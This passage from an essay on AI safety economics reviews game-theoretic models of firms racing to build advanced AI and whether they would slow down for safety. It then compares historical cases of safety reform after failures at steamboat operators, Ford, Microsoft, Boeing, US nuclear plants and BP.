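The result about information also depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes this assumption. When rivals learn each other's strength, those who find they are close cut corners on safety, but those who find they are far apart take fewer risks. The second effect matters more when a small lead is less decisive, so in races where luck plays a fair part, openness is often safer than secrecy.

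### Racing for something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of them into speed. Artificial general intelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they would expect success to leave them worse off.

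A firm may join a race that could destroy it because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe will hit the firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In a hypothetical example, five firms each have a business worth $100 billion. The first to build the new AI will gain another $200 billion, but whoever builds it, there is a 70% chance that it destroys all five. A firm with no rivals would not build it, because a 30% chance of having $300 billion is worth $90 billion, less than its existing business. If the other four are going to build it anyway, staying out leaves the firm with a 30% chance of keeping $100 billion, worth $30 billion. Joining adds a one-in-five chance of winning the extra $200 billion, which raises the expected value to $42 billion, provided that one more entrant does not add to the danger. So all five join, and each has an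 expected value of $42 billion instead of $100 billion.

A firm in this position could sincerely ask for regulation while racing as hard as it can, a point Bueno de Mesquita makes about AI executives who do both. In the model, extra resources raise risk above the critical market size and lower it below that size, so government limits on computing power could increase risk when there are few firms. Dziuda says that giving these firms more resources can improve safety because they then have enough for both safety and speed.

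Shah argued in 2019 that nobody wants to build unaligned AI. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains why people may contribute to a danger even when they know and care about it. In one example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity, but her own purchase adds very little to the problem, and she cannot spare the extra $9,900 for so small a benefit.

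In the other example, a developer must decide whether to release the largest model yet. He thinks there is a 1% chance that this model threatens everyone. He values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career. Cancelling the project would therefore avoid an expected loss worth less than a tenth of his career to him, and he would lose more than that by cancelling. If he also expects somebody else to release a similar model soon, cancelling achieves even less.

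Both examples depend on the harm being unlikely, gradual or remote. A developer who thought the next model had a 50% chance of killing him within the year would not have that excuse. AI Impacts expects cases like the two examples to be common, partly because the harm may come decades after the decision that led to it.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can push firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But they also found that a firm may wait to release its own AI so that its rivals do the risky experimenting for it.

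### When two firms will hold back

In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately holding back AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The same month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined whether firms that care only about profit could agree to slow down without government involvement.

In the model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever can happen at any time. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the leading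 firm gets further above the threshold. A firm that pauses while above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

Neither firm can pay to make the threshold rise faster, so delay is the only safety investment in the model. Delay is expensive because a firm's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

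Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, moving at speed g, they face no danger and their profits grow at g(α − β). A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today, so pacing is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but may stop at any moment. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. When the hazard is not constant, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, λ, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Racing is then worth

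1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing pays at least as well as racing when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to the speed of safety.

In one of their numerical cases, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is ½, so the condition requires λ to be at least 0.5. At λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, for each unit of current profit and racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace.

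Whether they will is another matter. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm could improve on by changing its own plan alone, and Fudenberg and Koh found three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

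The lower cutoff is the point above which firms do better if both pace than if both race. Below it, a firm that races gets at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace forever would last.

The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. When both firms slow, each loses some growth from its own progress but gains from its rival's slower progress, which is why the lower cutoff contains α − β. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing does not get that gain, so it loses the full (1 − g)α. It will slow down alone only if the danger is severe enough to justify doing so even briefly.

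At λ = 0.9, the firms can therefore keep racing even though both would prefer to stop. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety progress until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. If the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.340 per unit of current profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by never slowing.

Their figures imply enormous rates of growth and discounting, so milder ones may illustrate the gap better. If a firm's own racing adds 40% a year to its profits and its rival's racing subtracts 30%, with safety still moving at half speed, pacing is better for both firms once the effective hazard passes 5% a year. Racing, however, remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 20%.

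In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader eventually waits for it. If the leader is already far above the threshold, the wait would be long and dangerous, so the leader may prefer to race forever. An agreement that would work early on may therefore be impossible later.

These firms care about the disaster only because it would end their profits, so the risk could be far too high for the public and still be well below the level that would make them hold back.

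### What rivals can see

AI companies often use a new model internally for months before they release it. To capture this, Fudenberg and Koh added a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when that capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the firm's rival. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, the firms can still pace however long the delay is. In the middle region, pacing may work only if the delay is short.

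A firm that breaks an agreement to limit the pace of development can race in secret until its rival notices. By then it has a lead that the rival will never close, even at full speed, so the threat of racing in response is a much weaker deterrent.

In the example with λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40. If the hazard is the same anywhere above the threshold, cheating is worth 0.345 when the rival notices at once and approaches 0.417 when the rival takes very long to notice. With time measured in years, cheating becomes worth more than pacing once the delay exceeds about seven months. With the milder figures, a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15% a year, that break-even delay is about 40 months, so how long cheating can go unnoticed before an agreement fails depends heavily on the figures assumed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to openness, for example by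 letting outside evaluators track their internal models.

A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), models two firms that can each stop developing but can never start again. The danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, both stop at some finite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until the disaster comes.

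Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help, because each firm may then wait for proof that the other has stopped. If each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. According to the same paper, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

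These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond to restraint with restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect, because AI companies release models every few months and can change course between releases.

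### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than they would if they decided together. The model follows three labs through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. In the basic case, 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and makes every later model less dangerous, so delay can reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

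A racing lab has two reasons to hurry that the three labs would not have if they decided together. It bears only a third of the damage its speed does to the industry, and arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize that one of the labs will win anyway. Gan finds that a racing lab would accept another month of delay only if the delay reduced the danger 33 times as much as the three labs deciding together would require. Most of the difference comes from the prize.

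| | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing, with a head start half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the one that maximizes the labs' combined payoff, without counting anyone else's losses. Competition here makes the labs do much worse by their own standards, even without considering the public's interests.

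Requiring labs to spend more on safety only partly reduces the risk if they keep racing. In the model, making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6% under racing, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety share. With more safety research under way, a month of delay removes less danger, so the racing labs speed up. They put all of the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for serving customers. This response is probably exaggerated, because the model ignores real labs' need for revenue from customers. But Gan finds the same tendency when safety research becomes more productive, with faster racing cancelling 26–34% of the improvement across the cases tested.

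Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the value of a head start so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The model's own result is the comparison with the common rule, which also depends on these inputs, so none of the figures is a forecast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and by Gan's formula the takeoff period lasts about 48 months. If racing labs would take 36 months, labs under the common rule would take 84. If racing labs would take less than about 13 months, no value of a head start reproduces the assumed race.

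The most important input is probably how much extra time helps safety research. If it did not help, delay would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

One lab acting alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If that lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, as the common rule would require, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. A voluntary promise by all three would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed.

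Here Gan is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model a promise to slow down can enforce itself. Gan's labs choose a research share and stick to it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its promise. Openness can work in Gan's model too, but in a more radical form. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

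In theory, self-interest can restrain competing firms, provided they believe the danger to themselves is great and can see what their rivals are doing. Experiments are needed to show how people actually behave in such a race. The theory also suggests that a visible failure could matter even if no customers leave, because it could convince the firms that the danger is greater than they had thought. In the milder example, two firms that raised their estimate from 3% a year to 8% would move from a range where only racing is stable to one where pacing is possible. They would still have to trust each other enough to try pacing, and they would race again if a repair persuaded them that the danger had fallen back to 3%, even if the repair had not fixed the cause.

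## Industries in which failures harmed the customers

The market argument should be strongest where the people a product hurts are the people who pay for it. Steamboat passengers, car buyers, businesses that run Windows and airline passengers all nearly fit this description. Their suppliers could lose customers, and the failures were hard to hide.

These four cases are not a random sample, though. Historians write about steamboat safety because steamboats exploded. If customers' complaints made some other machine safe before it killed many people, few historians would study it, so famous disasters probably make markets look worse than they are.

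People tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do, so their response can also look more effective than it was. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compiled yearly figures for boiler explosions on America's western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The worst year was 1830, when about 1.15 people died per million miles travelled by passengers and crew. The government responded by paying for research into the causes, but the death rate fell by 94% in 1831, when that research had barely begun.

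Case histories are better at showing how a repair came about: who saw the danger, who paid, and whether the improvement lasted. Comparing many companies, as statistical studies of airlines do, is a better way to learn how often failures lead to repairs.

### Steamboat boilers

A steamboat's boilers were iron cylinders over a fire. In the early decades, the pump that fed them water ran off the shaft that drove the paddles. When the boat stopped at a landing, the pump stopped too, but the crew kept the fire burning so they would not have to build up steam again. The water level fell, the fire weakened the exposed metal, and the boiler could burst. Most explosions happened at or near a dock.

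Passengers could not see this danger, and for a long time the experts did not understand it. Crews knew that explosions tended to happen when the water in the boiler was low, but one popular theory held that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this between 1831 and 1836, partly by blowing up test boilers in a quarry. Their money came from what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Such research was a public good, so no single boat owner had much reason to pay for it. The findings spread slowly. The institute printed 500 copies of its report, and boatmen knew little of it until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of long extracts.

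States tried regulation first. Alabama required inspections in 1826, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that such laws covered only travel within one state and achieved almost nothing. Congress hesitated; according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), boat owners opposed regulation, experts disagreed about the causes, and many politicians doubted that the Constitution allowed it.

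In April 1838 an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati, and Congress passed its first safety law that year. The law required two boiler inspections a year but did not say what inspectors should check. Inspectors' only pay was $5 a visit from each boat's owner, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell later analysed.

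A second law, in 1852, made inspectors government employees. Every year they had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they could order repairs and license engineers. Western boat owners supported the licences. Langlois and colleagues suggest they did so because licensing stopped their rivals from saving money on unqualified engineers, an explanation that fits the theory of racing.

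| Western rivers | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before the first federal law | 3.5 | 27 |
| 1839–1852, under the weak law | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860, under the stronger law | 0.2 | 2.8 |

These are averages of the yearly rates. The rates were already falling before 1838, and when Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no effect of the weak first law, although the averages make it look as effective as the strong second one. They did find an effect of the second law. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1853 and 0.37 in 1860. The actual rate was 0.22 in both years, so the second law immediately brought the rate below the level the trend would have reached seven years later.

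That estimate is less secure than it looks, because the data cannot date the change precisely enough to separate the law's effect from that of other developments around the same time. Just before 1852, boats adopted better water gauges and a separate pump that kept feeding the boilers at the dock, and the 1849 report explained why boilers burst. When Langlois and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the law had started in 1854 or 1856, they still found an effect, though a weaker one.

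The long decline in risk per mile before 1852 supports the market argument, because an owner whose boiler burst could lose the boat. It doesn't prove the argument, since some of the knowledge came from the government. The decline also did not satisfy the public. By 1852 the risk per mile was a quarter of its 1838 level, but traffic had more than tripled, so about 240 people died on the western rivers, compared with about 280 in 1838. These counts are rough. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, gives more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law passed.

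### Ford, and whether safety sells

Car makers said for years that safety does not sell, and their main evidence was Ford's experience with its 1956 models. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979) re-examined that experience for the US road safety agency.

Ford had compared 81 crashed cars with seat belts to 81 similar ones without, and found about 60% less injury with belts. For 1956 it fitted every car with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way on impact, and it sold belts and dashboard padding as extras. It raised its advertising budget by 30%, to nearly $22 million, and set aside a third of that to promote safety. Then Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales. In late January 1956 Ford's managers ordered the publicity department to play safety down, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety.

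The sales figures do not support the saying. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while that of General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, stayed at 50.8%. Every company sold fewer cars in 1956 because it was a bad year for the industry. Ford also sold more safety equipment than it had expected. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding and 11–14% ordered belts, depending on the count. By comparison, 4% of buyers ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month.

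It is harder to show that the campaign raised sales. Some Ford officials thought it had sold 200,000 extra cars, but nobody knows how the cars would have sold without it. Chevrolet had restyled its models that year, and Ford had hardly changed its own. In a survey of Ford's buyers, 14% named safety as their most important reason for choosing the car. With that share of customers, a company has reason to sell safety features but not to put safety first.

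The campaign influenced competitors for a while. General Motors had said it would not offer belts, but it was offering them by the late autumn of 1955. Its executives disliked the subject because they thought that talk of crashes spoiled the pleasure of driving. According to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, they pressed former colleagues at Ford to drop the campaign. Ronan repeats Nader's account without independent proof. If the executives were right about drivers, a company that advertised safety might win customers from its rivals while shrinking the market for everyone, and the industry would do better by keeping quiet about safety.

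Buyers who wanted safety also had trouble recognising it. Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt in 1956, and two-thirds failed, including belts that car companies offered on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards.

Ronan blames the end of the campaign for a ten-year delay that led to 200,000 deaths. That figure is surely too high, because it assumes that everyone would have bought and worn belts, and that belts would have halved the number of deaths. Another car company, Nash, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

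In 1966 Congress passed a law that let the government set safety standards for all new cars, which had previously been left to the manufacturers. Nader had published *Unsafe at Any Speed* the year before, and General Motors strengthened his case by hiring detectives to investigate his private life. The government required seat belts from 1968. Deaths per mile driven fell by 8% in the decade to 1967 and by 39% in the decade to 1977, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. The law does not account for all of this improvement, because a lower national speed limit came in during the 1970s, and the death rate had also fallen by more than 40% between the mid-1940s and 1957, before any federal standards.

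Buyers who wanted safer cars could find them more easily once they could compare models. The US government began publishing crash-test results in 1979, and Euro NCAP, an independent European testing programme, followed in 1997. A Volvo earned four stars in the European test within months, though manufacturers had complained that nobody could build a car that would.

Car makers also designed for the tests, and several gave buyers who had paid for safety less protection on the side that wasn't tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, began crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Car makers strengthened their designs, and many cars soon earned good ratings. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings. Only one would have earned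 a good rating on that side.

### Microsoft, twice

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread through machines running Microsoft's software. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* lists them among the attacks that led Bill Gates to write to every employee on 15 January 2002. He told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. His reason was commercial, as he warned that otherwise people "simply won't be willing -- or able" to use the company's other work (quoted in Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo*, 2002).

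Within weeks, Microsoft put money and time into security. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reported that the company's Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system for all of February so that developers could take security training and review existing code. Microsoft later required this training every year. It also required an independent security review before releasing any product meant for businesses or connected to the internet.

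Microsoft responded soon after the worms of 2001, but long after the first warnings. When the memo came out, The Register, a technology news site, recalled that it had taken years of "grinding public humiliation" before Microsoft stopped its email program from launching malicious attachments automatically.

Microsoft counted 9 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days on sale, against 40 for its predecessor, Windows 2000. In a separate comparison covering the first year, it reported 63% fewer serious flaws. Both figures come from Microsoft and depend on how hard outsiders looked for flaws in each product. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005), who worked at Microsoft, described the new rules and called the results encouraging but too early to be conclusive. They also judged that fewer patches and happier customers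 were worth more than the rules cost. If they were right, Microsoft profited by making a safer product after its customers had been hurt and had complained.

Two decades later the US government examined the company again, in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government had obtained a signing key that let them forge the digital passes Microsoft's systems accept as proof of identity. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers use it to open the email of businesses and governments. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

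The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But after a large cloud outage that year, the company stopped replacing such keys by hand before it had finished a system to replace them automatically. Customers notice an outage immediately, but an old key doesn't affect them until someone steals it, so pressure from customers can easily favour reliability over security.

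Customers also had difficulty detecting security failures. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had bought a more expensive licence that included detailed records of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft therefore charged extra for information its customers needed to tell whether its product had failed them. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, but competition from them had not been enough to make Microsoft match them.

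Microsoft announced a new security programme in November 2023, after the intrusion and before the board reported. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) estimated the effort as equal to 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that is about $6 billion. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counted three of the programme's objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that logins designed to resist stolen passwords and fake websites now cover 99.97% of user-device pairs inside the company.

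The spending is clearly real, but these figures measure the protections Microsoft has installed and give little indication of how often attackers still get through. In January 2025 the government dismissed the members of the review board that had criticized the company's security, so they did not get to evaluate the changes.

### Boeing

Boeing's passengers have less influence than Microsoft's customers, because airlines buy the aircraft and few travellers choose a flight by aircraft model. Airlines want to avoid crashes, but they also want to save on fuel and pilot training, and they can measure those savings every month.

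The 737 MAX was an update of an older aircraft, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. The company wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the new one without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. The pilots' manuals did not describe the software.

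In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing began to rewrite the software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to a similar malfunction. The FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked. In March 2019 the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people.

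Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion. It redesigned the software to compare two sensors, accepted simulator training, set up a safety committee on its board, and started a company-wide programme to find hazards before they caused accidents.

An $18 billion penalty was not enough to make Boeing careful. In January 2024, minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX took off from Portland, Oregon, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of its side. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair, did not record the removal, and put the panel back without the bolts.

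This fault suggests that Boeing's repairs after the crashes had not changed how the company worked. It is not evidence that the software fix had failed, because a different fault caused the crashes. An expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, finished its inquiry into the blowout and blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also found that the hazard-finding programme had been inadequate in the two years before the accident, and that the FAA had not formally overseen it.

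Airlines could not easily punish Boeing by switching to Airbus, the only other large maker of such aircraft, because Airbus already had years of orders to fill. The government could punish Boeing more effectively. The FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the planes a month and did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025, after inspecting its factories. In a separate agreement with prosecutors over the two crashes, Boeing promised to spend $455 million on safety, quality and legal compliance.

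## Industries in which failures harmed workers and outsiders

Boeing's passengers can refuse to fly, but people who live near a nuclear plant, work at a refinery or cross the road in front of a driverless car can't respond to an accident by taking their business elsewhere. If safety spending depends on customers, it should rise less in these industries after an accident and fall back sooner. That often happened, but the American nuclear industry kept up its safety effort for decades.

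### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant running at low power, and the operators had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn other owners, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

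A presidential commission told the industry that October to set and police its own standards. In December, nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the owners' shared fate, since the public and the government were unlikely to distinguish careful owners from careless ones after another meltdown. A bad plant anywhere therefore threatened every owner's investment. Most utilities also had regional monopolies then, so a company that taught others a safer method did not lose customers to them.

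The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, described how INPO worked in 2010. INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks reviewing their findings.

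Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant that the plant shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected what owners paid for insurance. American law limits how much a plant's owner must pay outsiders after an accident, which weakens the threat of lawsuits. But owners insure their own property and the cost of lost power through a mutual company, in which they pay for one another's accidents. This insurer could see INPO's grades and charged more for sites with worse ones. No owner had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight.

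The insurers that covered claims from outsiders did not receive INPO's reports, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The financial pressure therefore came mostly from the danger to the owners' own property. That pressure also helped protect the neighbours, because an accident bad enough to hurt them would probably also wreck an expensive plant. Some AI failures would harm outsiders without damaging the developer's property, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon.

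Pressure from other executives could be slow to work, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania INPO needed the legal authority of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Employees there were sleeping on the job, and INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984. INPO, which has no legal authority over its members, sent letters and more inspectors, but the problems continued until the NRC shut the plant in 1987. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

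By 2010 American plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. What the oil spill commission calls their collective radiation accident rate had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Much of this paid for itself. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes an INPO executive who says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or just under $1 million per reactor, so it would cover its own cost by preventing one such shutdown per reactor every ten years. (Making the repairs that inspectors recommend costs extra.)

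INPO's share of the improvement is harder to measure, because the government tightened its own rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. In 1996, *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that owners had still not made, at 62 or more plants.

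INPO's success also gave the government a reason to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Over a later two-year period, the NRC decided about a dozen times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already told the industry privately. GAO objected that this kept the public from learning about the problems.

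In 2026 the NRC is again planning fewer inspections, and its chair cites the industry's strong safety culture as a justification. But many of the companies now designing reactors have never run one and have not joined INPO. In April only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged even to INPO's scheme for suppliers. The American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that TerraPower became the first such company to join INPO itself in July. An established owner has billions of dollars to lose if another company has an accident. A start-up that has built nothing has less to lose, and it has not seen the savings from fewer shutdowns.

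### BP, from Texas City to the Gulf of Mexico

An oil company must manage two kinds of safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Personal injuries are common enough for managers to count every month, but even a badly run refinery can go many years without a major explosion.

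On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's managers could see the danger beforehand. In 2002, after the outdated equipment involved in the explosion had caused several serious releases, they considered removing it but kept it, partly to save money. Twenty-three people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion. BP had also promised to learn from three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, yet it set a target of cutting the Texas City refinery's budget by 25% in 2005.

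The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot give companies orders, urged BP to appoint an independent panel. BP appointed one, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were also safe from explosions. It also found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries.

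BP accepted the recommendations and committed substantial money and staff to its refineries. An independent expert who monitored the refineries reported that they had met nearly all their targets for 2009, though much remained to be done. Many other oil companies audited their process safety after the panel's report, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners apply safety lessons from BP Texas City explosion*.

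The panel's assignment covered only the refineries, but BP designed a new safety system for the whole company. It announced the system in 2006 and began to introduce it widely in 2008. However, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that the system was only starting to reach BP's drilling teams in the Gulf of Mexico when they planned the Macondo well.

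The team assessed the well's risks with an older method, designed mainly to make drilling more efficient. The team rated losing control of the well as a "medium" risk that might cost $1 million to $3 million. For medium risks, the method called for further precautions only if they would save money, and BP took none. BP's risk managers in the Gulf had until June 2010 to align their practices with the company's new standard.

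On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the well and set fire to the rig, the *Deepwater Horizon*. Eleven workers died, and the spill cost BP tens of billions of dollars, thousands of times the team's estimate. Even a company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes will spend too little on safety if it underestimates the damage this badly.

In January 2010 BP listed blowouts as one of the two greatest major-accident risks in its Gulf drilling, and it drew up plans to control them. But the plans covered only the rigs BP owned. Rented rigs accounted for most of the risk, and the *Deepwater Horizon* was rented from Transocean. Under its own standards, BP was supposed to study such risks with its contractors, but it did not do this for any rented rig.

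BP said in 2012 that it had since made substantial changes throughout its operations (Los Angeles Times, *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*, 2012). Yet in its 20th-anniversary digest on Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board repeated a lesson from a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, that companies must stop old failures, such as overfilled vessels, from happening again. Toledo was one of the five refineries that the Baker panel had examined.

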